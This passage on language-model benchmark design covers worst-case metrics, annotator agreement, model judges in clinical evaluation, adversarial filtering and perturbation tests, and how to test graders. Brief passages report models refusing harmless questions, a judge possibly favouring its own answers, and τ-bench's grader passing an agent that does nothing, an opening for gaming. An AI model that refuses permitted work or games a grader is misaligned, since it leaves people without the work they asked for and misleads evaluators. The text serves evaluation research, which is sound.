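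Most of the models came out in 2024, so the scores are of little use for judging current ones. CLEAR also gives every item the same weight, which is a weakness in legal work because a wrong remedy could do more harm than a missing procedural detail. The evidence that its judge is reliable is partly indirect. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed closely on the comparisons, but two models can agree with each other and still differ from a lawyer.

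### Medicine: the worst answer

An average can hide a rare dangerous answer. Suppose a researcher asks two models the same emergency question ten times and scores the replies with a rubric that allows negative points, as HealthBench's does. Model A scores 70% every time. Model B also averages 70%, but it scores 80% nine times and −20% once, when it tells the patient to wait at home.

A worst-case score separates them. OpenAI reports one for HealthBench, called worst-at-k, which is the expected score of the worst of *k* replies. With the *n* scores in order from the lowest, *s*₁, to the highest, *s*ₙ, the formula is:

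worst-at-k = the sum over *i* of *s*ᵢ × C(*n* − *i*, *k* − 1)/C(*n*, *k*)

With four replies, model A still scores 70%. Model B's dangerous reply has a 40% chance of being among the four, so model B scores 0.4 × (−20%) + 0.6 × 80%, or 40%.

A worst-case score can reflect only the failures that occur during the test. If a model gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 replies, a test with 200 replies has an 82% chance of containing none. Even if a test of 300 replies contains no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Designers can make the test more sensitive by including more conversations in which a bad answer would do serious harm. They should also report the number of dangerous answers separately, since a worst-at-k score doesn't show whether the worst reply was dangerous or merely incomplete.

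### When every try has to succeed

If each reply is simply right or wrong, the worst of *k* replies is right only when all of them are. The chance of this is called pass^k:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*)

A model with a 90% chance of success on each independent try has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 65.6% chance of succeeding all four times. The first figure matters to a mathematician who needs one proof and has a checker, while the second matters to a company whose software handles four similar requests with no one checking the results.

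Pass@4 and pass^4 are equal when a model is perfectly consistent. If it always solves the same 90% of items and always fails the rest, both are 90%. The gap between them measures how much a model's success varies from one try to the next.

Researchers at Google DeepMind and Google built a benchmark around this gap in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variants that change details such as names or colours but test the same skill.

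Each model answered every question six times. The main metric, family pass^4, is the chance that four tries at each of the four questions would all succeed, for 16 right answers in total. This is very strict. If a model gets three of the questions right all six times and the fourth right five times out of six, it is right on 96% of its tries, but its family pass^4 is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four tries at the fourth question avoid the mistake.

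| Model | Single try | At least one of 16 | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 99.3% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes. Mistakes in reading images, such as miscounting objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers.

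Even here, the designers had to decide how to score refusals. They counted them as failures, because a model has no good reason to refuse such harmless questions. If refusals counted as successes, Claude Opus 5.5's family pass^4 would rise from 63.0% to 67.4%.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had got wrong, so the results don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly. Someone who made random mistakes at that rate would get 16 questions in a row right only about 21% of the time.

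A strict metric also magnifies the effect of grading mistakes. An audit by another model found that about 0.3% of all answers were marked wrong but might be defensible. If a grader wrongly failed that share of a perfect model's answers at random, the model would lose about 5 points on family pass^4. That is large compared with GPT-6.2 Astra's shortfall of 7.6 points, but real grading mistakes probably cluster on a few questions, which would lower the score less.

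### How to adapt a metric

A designer who wants to use a metric in a new field can test it in four steps:

1. **List the costly errors.** Ask the people who will use the answers what would harm them, and whether they can discard a bad try.
2. **Collect expert judgments.** Have specialists rank or mark a sample of real answers without seeing the metric's scores.
3. **Compare the orders.** Check how often the metric and the experts prefer the same answer or model.
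4. **Repeat the comparison when models improve.** Use answers from the new models, not the original sample.

In the first step, a hospital that translates medicine leaflets would put reversed warnings and wrong doses at the top of the list. The sample in the second step should include some of these errors, even if they are rare. Otherwise, a metric that misses them could still agree with the experts almost every time. Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how closely any metric can match them.

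The third step can make a metric look more reliable than it is if the models vary widely in quality. Suppose a designer compares two weak models and three strong ones, which makes ten pairs. The metric correctly orders the seven pairs that include a weak model but gets all three pairs of strong models wrong. It agrees with the experts 70% of the time, but it is wrong about every pair that a buyer is likely to choose between. Designers should therefore also report the agreement among the best models alone, where BLEU became least useful.

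MathArena's final-answer benchmark shows why the last step is necessary. It originally graded answers with a program that recognised equivalent mathematical expressions. As the problems got harder, the program made more mistakes and people had to correct it more often. In August 2026, Dekoninck and colleagues replaced the program with a model judge. They had first tested the judge on every earlier edition, where it graded 99.65% of the responses correctly.

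## How far do annotators agree, and how much agreement is enough?

Two graders marking the same set of answers will usually disagree on some of them. Designers therefore have two or more graders mark the same sample and measure how often they agree. High agreement means the labels are repeatable, although the graders could still share a mistake.

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of answers that two graders label the same way. Its weakness is that two graders who pass almost everything will agree most of the time, even if neither can tell a good answer from a bad one. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

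κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two graders would agree if each gave out their actual number of passes and fails at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In both columns below, the two graders agree on 90 of 100 answers.

| | Each passes 50 | Each passes 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 85 |
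| Both fail | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Chance agreement | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82 |
| **Kappa** | (0.90 − 0.50)/0.50 = **0.80** | (0.90 − 0.82)/0.18 = **0.44** |

In the second column, each grader fails ten answers, but they agree on only five of them. That is a poor result if the grading is meant to find bad answers.

The same thing happened in MedQADE, the German medical benchmark. Philipp and colleagues report that pairs of physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from the small model Gemma 3 4B and 82.9% of those from the larger Gemma 3 27B, but kappa was lower for the small model, at 0.618 compared with 0.656. Only 13.6% of the small model's answers were correct, so two physicians who marked nearly every answer as incorrect would often agree.

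Other statistics suit other kinds of label.

| Statistic | When to use it |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Always, alongside one of the others |
| Cohen's kappa | Two graders and unordered labels, such as pass or fail |
| Weighted kappa | Two graders and an ordered scale |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Several graders, or some missing labels |
| Rank correlation | When only the order of the answers matters |

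Weighted kappa gives more weight to larger disagreements. In the most common version, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 4 and 5. *Unified Multi-Dimensional Benchmark for Complex Graph Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.903 between two computer science students who rated 20 tasks from 1 to 5. Krippendorff's alpha, defined earlier for physicians' ratings of difficulty, would be 0.80 and 0.45 for the two pairs of graders in the first table, almost the same as kappa.

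Kendall's tau, a common rank correlation, is the share of answer pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If the graders rank four answers and differ only on which of the top two is better, they agree on five of the six pairs, and tau is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Because tau compares only order, two graders have a tau of 1 even if one always gives two points less than the other.

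Researchers often call a kappa between 0.61 and 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect", but these labels are only a convention. In *BLUEX v2* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, two people agreed on 94.5% of 200 decisions, for a kappa of 0.82. A model judge agreed with one of them on 89.5%, for a kappa of 0.69. The judge disagreed with that person nearly twice as often as the two people disagreed with each other, a bigger difference than a reader might expect from the labels.

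### What clinical studies found

Much of the recent evidence comes from medicine, where expert grading is especially expensive. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used model judges. Thirteen reported raw agreement with experts, ranging from 0.66 to 0.96 with a median of 0.83. Ten reported kappa, ranging from 0.59 to 0.88. The study with the lowest kappa had a raw agreement of 0.80, and here too one label was much more common than the others.

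The choice of reference can greatly change the result. One judge in the review agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time. Matching at least one expert is easy when the experts disagree. Suppose three experts pass or fail each answer, and they split on 40% of the answers. A judge that tosses a coin would match at least one expert on every split answer and on half of the rest, or 70% of all answers. It would match the majority on only 50%.

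A judge's agreement with human annotators can also fall when the material changes. In another study in the review, Claude Opus 4.6 had a kappa of 0.78 when it checked medical concepts, but only 0.24 when the researchers had altered them.

In *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) compared rubrics written by clinicians with rubrics written by a model across 823 clinical encounters, most of them real. They tested Hyperscribe, a system that turns recordings of medical visits into notes for the patient's chart. Two clinicians each wrote a rubric for every encounter, and the model o3 wrote a third. A language model then used each rubric to score ten notes per encounter from each of seven versions of Hyperscribe. The team measured how similarly two rubrics ranked the ten notes.

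| Versions of Hyperscribe | Median score of the notes | Tau, clinician and clinician | Tau, clinician and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First four | 83–84% | 0.47–0.57 | 0.34–0.44 |
| Last three | 94–95% | 0.38–0.43 | 0.42–0.46 |

At first, the clinicians' rubrics agreed better with each other than with o3's, but the gap closed in the later experiments, mostly because the clinicians' rubrics agreed less with each other. Nearly all the later notes were good, which left little to rank them by. Shah and colleagues also credit improvement in o3's rubrics, but o3 wrote only one rubric per encounter, so its rubrics apparently stayed the same while the notes changed.

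The clinicians did not rank the ten notes, so the study compares rubrics, all applied by the same model, rather than direct clinical judgments. It still makes a good case for adding model-written rubrics to a clinician's, since they cost about $0.02 each instead of $29.50. Canvas Medical, which makes Hyperscribe, funded the work.

The largest direct comparison of physicians is in *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese benchmark with 30 yes-or-no criteria for each medical case. Two separate groups, of 90 and 45 physicians, graded the replies of 11 models to 250 cases, for a total of 82,500 decisions per group. The team measured agreement with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Scores ranged from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on the model, with a mean of 0.772.

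Both groups marked about half of the criteria as met, so a macro-F1 of 0.772 corresponds to a raw agreement of roughly 77% and a kappa of about 0.54. On a typical reply, the groups would disagree on about seven of the 30 criteria. Agreement was lowest on replies from Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The hardest replies to grade were often plausible overall but only implied important details, such as when to seek emergency care. One physician might give credit for an implied detail while another wanted it stated explicitly.

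#### What 95.37% agreement leaves open

PhysAssistBench tests models that help a doctor by searching patient records and questioning a simulated patient. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's judge, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed with human annotators on 3,685 of 3,864 criteria, or 95.37%. The paper doesn't report kappa. The graded answers came from GLM-5, which met about 70% of the criteria. If the judge and the annotators each passed 70%, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa would be about 0.89, so the observed agreement would be well above chance.

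The annotators were researchers in clinical AI and language processing, so the 95% figure doesn't show whether a physician would agree with the judge. It also doesn't show how often two annotators would agree with each other, which makes it hard to say whether 95% is high for this task. The check covered only GLM-5's answers, but the benchmark ranks 14 models, including GPT-5.4 mini, which is also the judge. If the judge favoured its own answers, as some judges do, this check would not reveal it.

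### Do finer scales reduce agreement?

A scale with more levels can record more information, but it also gives graders more ways to disagree. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), two people independently judged whether an experimental change to an Italian language model had restored its correct answers. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.68 with two labels and 0.54 with five. The study was small, and some drop is expected because ordinary kappa counts a 3 against a 4 as a complete disagreement.

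*ResearchRubrics* (2025), which grades long research reports, found a similar effect when it added a label for partial credit. Agreement between people and model judges, measured by macro-F1, fell from 0.72–0.76 with two labels to 0.53–0.57 with three. Part of this drop also occurs because random guessing scores lower with more labels, about 0.50 with two equally common labels and 0.33 with three. The judges were therefore roughly half of the way from guessing to perfect agreement with two labels, and a third of the way with three.

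A coarser scale isn't always better, though. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared 12 people with six models and found the strongest agreement on a scale from 0 to 5 and the weakest on a scale from 0 to 10. A designer who needs partial credit can often split one criterion into two yes-or-no criteria. In the swallowed-battery example, one criterion could be that the reply mentions the emergency department, and the other that it says to go immediately.

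### How to get more reliable labels

Graders need written guidelines that define each label and settle common borderline cases. In MedQADE, a correct answer had to be medically accurate and complete enough, with no false statements, but its wording could differ from the reference. The physicians grading the answers could abstain if a question was outside their expertise. On the hardest questions, the median physician abstained on 13.7% of answers, while Gemini 3 Flash never abstained on any question. A benchmark that uses a model judge may therefore need another way to find the answers that need a specialist.

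Before the real grading starts, a calibration round lets graders label the same practice answers, discuss their differences and improve the guidelines. For example, the physicians in ClinConsensus could have agreed in advance whether an implied warning counts. MedQADE had no such round, so its agreement figures measure how far physicians agree when they have only written instructions.

During the real grading, at least two people should label each answer without seeing each other's labels. This shows where the guidelines are unclear and prevents a senior colleague's opinion from deciding the result. Disagreements then have to be settled, which is called adjudication. A third person can cast an equal vote, a senior expert can make the final decision, or the original graders can discuss the disagreement and settle it themselves.

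MedQADE used a third vote only on questions where the first two physicians left at least one answer without a majority. Of 18,000 answers that normally had two ratings, 2,770 had no majority, and the third vote settled 2,537 of them. With only two labels to choose from, a third vote always produces a majority unless somebody abstains, so the number settled doesn't show that the majority was right.

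Extra votes help when graders make independent mistakes. If each physician gives the right label 85% of the time, a majority of three is right about 94% of the time. But if all three misread the question in the same way, the extra votes only make the wrong label look more certain.

Designers should report how much graders agreed before any discussion, as Davide and Collovà did. Graders may agree on everything after a discussion, but this is weak evidence that another team would choose the same labels.

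Better guidelines can remove only some of the disagreement between annotators. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, each of which paired one reply with one criterion. The choice of criterion explained only about 4% to 7% of the variation in whether they disagreed. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so a few careless graders didn't cause the disagreement.

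### Why disagreement limits rankings

One model's small lead over another can depend on which expert graded them. For example, two experts might agree on the grades for 90 of each model's 100 answers, and their disagreement on the other 10 could change which model leads.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both experts pass | 70 | 70 |
| Only the first expert passes | 7 | 3 |
| Only the second expert passes | 3 | 7 |
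| **Score from the first expert** | **77** | 73 |
| **Score from the second expert** | 73 | **77** |

Adding questions solves the problem if the disagreements are random, because they gradually cancel out. But if the first expert consistently prefers A's brief replies and the second prefers B's cautious ones, the lead would still reverse even with 10,000 questions.

Borgohain and Mariathas found that some HealthBench physicians were consistently stricter than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in their labels. Most of the variation was specific to the case, and much of that could average out over thousands of cases. However, they did not test whether some physicians consistently favour particular models, a bias that would change a ranking.

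Rankings can also stay similar when judges differ greatly in strictness. On ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of the criteria as met, compared with 51.0% and 54.3% for the two groups of physicians. A smaller judge trained on physicians' labels agreed with the physicians more closely, yet four of the top five models were the same under both judges.

Rankings are less reliable when scores are close. On the English version of PhysAssistBench, the top four models scored between 68.0% and 69.4%. The judge and the annotators disagreed on 4.6% of the criteria they checked, so a small difference in how the judge grades each model could change the order.

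If a strict grader marks only model A and a lenient one marks only model B, B gets an unfair advantage. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of translation, therefore favours having the same person rate the different systems' versions of a text. Subjective tasks may need far more graders than most benchmarks use. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) estimated how many graders each item needs for a reliable comparison between models. On one dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, the best number rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each person's grading habits.

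#### Can a judge agree with experts more than they agree with each other?

Researchers often treat the agreement between two experts as the highest agreement a model judge can reach. This limit is too low if the experts make independent mistakes. Two physicians who each give the right label 85% of the time will agree on 74.5% of answers, because sometimes only one of them is wrong. A perfect judge would agree with each physician 85% of the time.

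In ClinConsensus, the trained judge agreed with each of two groups of physicians (macro-F1 of 0.844 and 0.808) more than the groups agreed with each other (an average of 0.772). The judge may have learned what physicians generally think without copying any individual's random errors. But single labels can't show how good such a judge is, because one that agrees with each physician 85% of the time could be perfect or could share some of their mistakes.

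#### How much is enough?

No single kappa threshold is right for every benchmark. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) lists public datasets with kappas from 0.09 to 0.94. It warns against treating a score based on one grader, or even a panel of three or five, as a score against the truth.

How much agreement is enough depends on the claim. A kappa of 0.6 may be enough to show that one model is 20 points better than another, but not to establish a two-point lead or to decide whether a particular medical reply is safe. A practical test is to rank the models separately with each expert's labels. If a lead disappears with a different expert's labels, the benchmark should report a tie.

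### Is disagreement noise or information?

Many designers treat disagreement as noise. They assume that each answer has a right label, which good graders would eventually find if they had enough information. The best evidence for this view comes from the HealthBench analysis. A separate group of physicians had sorted some of the conversations by whether they involved uncertainty and, if so, what kind.

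| Kind of conversation | Cases on which physicians disagreed |
|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 13.2% |
| Genuine medical uncertainty only | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 28.0% |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. This may be because physicians can agree on how to reply even when the medicine is uncertain, for instance by explaining both options. If so, designers could reduce disagreement by adding the missing facts, such as the patient's age or current medicines.

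However, the three categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Some of the rest could be random. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same breast biopsies twice and gave borderline cases the same diagnosis only 53% of the time. No physician in the HealthBench data graded the same case twice, so we can't tell from it how much of the disagreement is random.

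Other researchers want to keep the full spread of labels, because some questions have more than one reasonable answer. Whether a sarcastic comment is toxic may depend on who reads it. A majority vote turns a 6–4 split and a 10–0 result into the same label, and a model that outputs the minority label is marked wrong.

Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, provide the strongest evidence that this can lead to bad decisions. They compared five commercial models as judges of toxic language. The usual method makes each annotator choose one label, combines the choices into one right answer, and selects the judge that matches that answer most often. That judge performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable labels.

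The problem comes from forcing graders to choose one label. Suppose people find both "toxic" and "not toxic" reasonable for a comment, but usually pick "not toxic" when they have to choose. A judge that also accepts both labels but usually picks "toxic" will usually look wrong, even though it agrees with people about which labels are reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting graders select every label they find reasonable. Their result depends partly on one toxicity dataset and a simulation of how people choose between labels they find reasonable, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

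The two sides' best evidence concerns different kinds of question. Physicians may disagree because a conversation leaves out the patient's age, in which case the question needs fixing and a majority vote would only hide the gap. Readers may disagree about whether a joke is offensive even when they have all the facts, so a single label misrepresents them. Designers often can't tell in advance which kind of question they have, but they can ask graders to give a reason when they are unsure. They can then fix the items that lack information and publish every individual label for the rest, since readers can calculate a majority vote from the individual labels but can't recover those labels from the vote.

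## How is adversarial testing built into a benchmark?

Even when annotators agree on every label, a model can reach the right answers by a shortcut, such as picking the longest option when that is usually correct. Adversarial testing is a search for cases that expose such weaknesses. Benchmark designers use it to choose items that models fail, to alter items that models already solve, and to check whether a grader gives credit for bad work.

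### Choosing items that models fail

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, built 113,000 multiple-choice questions about what happens next in a video. In one of them, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and the right ending is that she nervously sets her fingers on the keys. The right endings came from real video captions. The wrong ones were harder to get, because people who write wrong answers tend to leave clues in their length and wording. The team therefore had a language model write them, and used a procedure called adversarial filtering to pick the ones that were hardest to spot:

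1. The language model writes 1,023 possible endings for each caption.
2. A program splits the captions at random into a training part and a test part.
3. It trains a classifier on the training part to tell real endings from generated ones.
4. In the test part, it replaces generated endings that the classifier spots easily with others that the classifier finds more convincing.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with a new split each time, until the classifier does little better than guessing.
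6. People check the surviving endings and remove any that are gibberish or that fit the scene too well.

People answered 88% of the finished questions correctly, but the best models of the time scored below 60%. BERT, a language model from Google, soon scored above 86%.

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, investigated how BERT had done it. They trained and tested BERT on damaged versions of the questions.

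| What BERT was given | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The whole question | 86.7% |
| The four endings, without the scene | 74.8% |
| The four endings, without the scene and with their words shuffled | 60.4% |
| (Random guessing) | 25% |

Predicting what the woman at the piano does next requires knowing that there is a piano, so BERT must have been detecting differences in style between human and machine writing. SWAG's classifier had missed these differences because it used only simple features, such as length and common words.

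Repeating the filtering with BERT as the classifier was not enough. BERT could still find the real ending about 75% of the time, because the old language model's endings were too unlike human ones. When the team used endings from a newer model, GPT, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. The team used GPT and BERT to build HellaSwag, a set of 70,000 questions that also draws on how-to articles. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT scored 47.3%. That gap had also closed by 2023, when OpenAI reported 95.3% for GPT-4.

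People can also search for failures by writing questions for a live model. In Adversarial NLI, a benchmark from 2020, a writer read a short passage and had to write a statement that the passage supports, contradicts or leaves open. A model immediately judged which of the three applied. If the model was right, the writer tried again. If it was wrong, other people checked the writer's label before the statement went into the benchmark. Suppose the passage says that a museum closes at six and that Mary arrived at half past six. A writer might try "Mary had half an hour to look around", hoping the model would match the words and miss the contradiction. The writers faced a stronger model in each of three rounds. Dynabench, a later platform, applied the same approach to other tasks.

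### Does the score depend on the filter?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) agree that ordinary benchmarks saturate too quickly. But they object to adversarial filtering as a solution, because a new model can top a filtered benchmark either by making fewer mistakes than the model used as the filter or just by making different ones.

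An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Models A and B each solve 95% of easy items, 60% of medium items and 10% of hard items, so both score 64% on a pool of 1,000. Within each tier, B's mistakes are assumed to be unrelated to A's. The designer then keeps only the items that A fails.

| Tier | Items in the pool | Items kept | A's right answers | B's right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
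| Easy | 400 | 20 | 0 | 19 |
| Medium | 400 | 160 | 0 | 96 |
| Hard | 200 | 180 | 0 | 18 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **360** | **0 (0%)** | **133 (37%)** |

B leads by 37 points only because A was the filter. Real models share many of their mistakes, so the distortion is usually smaller. HellaSwag offers only weak evidence that it is small. BERT was the filter and still scored highest of the models tested, ahead of GPT, which scored 41.7%. But GPT had written the wrong endings, most of the other models were weaker than BERT to begin with, and HellaSwag's filter replaced wrong options instead of discarding whole questions.

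Bowman and Dahl also object that adversarial filtering can remove the items that test the ability a benchmark is meant to measure. If the model used for filtering already understands negation, most of the negation items are removed. A later model that can't handle the word "not" then loses almost no points, even though nobody would say it understands language.

Filtering also distorts the tiers. Easy items make up 40% of the pool in the example but less than 6% of the filtered set, and the 20 that remain are unusual, since A normally solves such items. (Some may remain only because their answer keys are wrong, a problem that the next section examines in Humanity's Last Exam, another benchmark filtered against models.) Without a proper easy tier, a benchmark can't show where a model's competence ends. A scores 0% on the filtered set, and it would get the same score if it couldn't solve anything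 at all. A simple remedy is to set aside a random sample of the pool before filtering and report scores on both the sample and the filtered set.

Defenders of adversarial collection reply that fixed benchmarks are worse. Dynabench's documentation, which Bowman and Dahl quote, says that such benchmarks saturate, contain artifacts and encourage researchers to overfit. Zellers and colleagues had already argued in *HellaSwag* that designers should build a harder version of a benchmark whenever models catch up, and that a task should count as solved only when nobody can build another. If each round uses the newest models as adversaries, no single model's weaknesses shape the benchmark for long.

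Using several rounds, each with its own adversary, is a good way to avoid depending on one model, but it doesn't restore the missing skills, because each round still leaves out what its adversary can do. It also makes progress hard to track, since a score of 50% in the first round and 50% in the third may reflect very different abilities.

Cost is the defenders' stronger argument. Bowman and Dahl would rather have ordinary benchmarks that are harder, larger and better checked. But when models are nearly perfect, most unfiltered items no longer distinguish between them, so the benchmark has to be very large. By their own optimistic estimate, 500,000 items with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. They do see a place for occasional adversarial contests, in which people look for failures in every competing model and compare how hard they are to find. This is fairer than a single filter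 because people attack each model separately.

### Changing items that models solve

Designers can also take an existing item and change a detail that shouldn't matter. This method doesn't depend on any particular model's mistakes, and it allows a direct comparison between the old and new versions.

In the best-known case, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024, *GSM-Symbolic*) turned 100 GSM8K word problems into templates with slots for names and numbers. Each template had conditions that kept the problem sensible, such as requiring the number of sweets to divide evenly among the children. The team generated 50 versions of each problem, making 50 tests of 100 items, and ran 25 models on them.

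| Change | Effect on the models |
|---|---|
| Names only | Scores vary a little and stay close to the original |
| Numbers | Scores vary more and fall further |
| One or two extra conditions | Scores fall further with each one |
| An irrelevant fact | Scores fall by up to 65% |

In one problem with an irrelevant fact, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such results as a sign that language models imitate solutions from their training data instead of really reasoning.

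The spread in scores across the 50 tests, which they found striking, is weaker evidence than it looks. It was more than 12 points for one model and about 15 for another. The spread does show that names and numbers affect the outcome, because a model that always solved the same 80 templates would score 80% every time. But each test has only 100 items. If a model had an 80% chance of solving each item, the standard error would be 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 tests would typically be about 18 points apart.

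*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2026) repeated the comparison between the original problems and the new versions for 20 of the models, using a statistical method that did not treat 50 versions of one problem as 50 independent problems. Only eight models showed a statistically significant change, even before any correction for testing 20 models at once. The researchers also found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had said that the range did not increase significantly. When they accounted for the larger numbers, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Those four models may have had trouble with arithmetic on larger numbers rather than with reasoning.

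With only 100 original problems, a real drop could fail to reach statistical significance. In the first study, 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on the typical new version, which is hard to attribute to luck even though all the models faced the same 100 originals. Długosz and colleagues also didn't test the addition of irrelevant facts, which had the largest effect, and all their models had under 30 billion parameters. Their results weaken the general claim about reasoning more than they explain the errors caused by irrelevant facts, as in the kiwi problem.

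#### Do newer models still fail?

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used a language model to produce 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems, with seven kinds of change at five levels each. Automatic checks removed versions that had accidentally changed the meaning. The table shows some of the results for four models, the newest from 2025. The last three columns give more weight to larger changes to the text.

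| Model | Original | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98.0% | 96.5% | 96.6% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.3% | 91.7% | 94.7% | 74.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 89.3% | 86.7% | 68.3% | 69.2% |
| Phi-4-mini | 72.3% | 68.5% | 72.9% | 56.1% |

Irrelevant sentences barely affected the two strongest models in Golsefid's test, compared with a 65% drop in the kiwi test. However, the irrelevant facts in the kiwi test seemed to call for a subtraction or some other operation, so Golsefid's added sentences may have been easier to ignore.

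Another group of changes made the problems unanswerable, so the right response was to object. The four models objected to between 92% and 95% of the problems with missing information. When the premise was impossible, such as Oliver picking 44 kiwis and giving away 60, three of the models objected only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly did the arithmetic. The fourth, the small Phi-4-mini, objected 47% of the time.

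These last figures need caution because the judge, GPT-4o mini, was also one of the models tested, and nobody compared its verdicts with a person's. The prompt also told the models to return a number, which may have discouraged objections, although the models still objected when information was missing. More recent models may do better. On BrokenArXiv, the set of false mathematical statements described earlier, GPT-6 Astra did not claim to have proved any of the statements.

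#### Small edits that change the answer

Changing only names and wording does not catch a model that ignores part of the question if that part never affects the right answer. Designers can therefore make a small edit that does change the right answer, and give credit only if the model answers both the original and the edited question correctly.

A benchmark can test for memorisation by pairing a question with a slightly altered version that has a different answer. A good example is the question of how many ways four distinguishable balls can be put into two indistinguishable boxes. The answer is 8, but changing "indistinguishable" to "distinguishable" raises it to 16. A model that has memorised the original will answer 8 both times and fail the pair. Requiring both correct answers also reduces the effect of luck, since a model guessing among four options gets both right only one time in 16.

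Sets of such edits, usually written by experts, are called contrast sets. Bowman and Dahl have doubts about filtering but consider contrast sets a promising way to repair a benchmark. Experts add what they think is missing, regardless of what a particular model gets wrong, but they may mostly add problems they already find interesting.

### Testing the grader before release

Designers can test a grader in much the same way, by giving it work whose quality they already know.

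| What the designer submits | Expected result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Close to 0% | Some tasks pass by default |
| Random answers | The chance rate | The answers are too easy to guess |
| Plausible but wrong work | Fail | The checks are too weak |
| A known correct solution | Pass | The checks are too strict, or the task is broken |

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes tests like these in its Agentic Benchmark Checklist, for benchmarks where an AI agent carries out a task in several steps. The first part of the checklist covers whether an agent needs the ability being tested to complete a task, and the second covers whether passing the check means that the task is complete. The third covers what the designers report, including the score of a trivial agent.

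Of the ten popular benchmarks checked, seven had problems with the first part of the checklist, seven had problems with the second, and all ten fell short on reporting. Only GAIA's designers had published a result that could count as a trivial agent's, which they got from a plain search engine.

The clearest failure was in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents in a simulated airline and a simulated shop. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse. The grader checked whether the booking database was unchanged at the end, so an agent that did nothing would also pass.

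| Agent | Airline tasks passed | Shop tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 38% | 6.0% |
| Outputs all the data | 40% | 9.6% |

An agent that did nothing would have scored 38% on the airline tasks, beating an agent running GPT-4o, which had scored 35%. It would be better to report separate scores for requests that the agent should carry out and requests that it should refuse. The idle agent would then get 0% on the first group and 100% on the second. Subtracting 38 points from every score wouldn't fix the problem, because a real agent may wrongly change bookings that the idle agent leaves alone.

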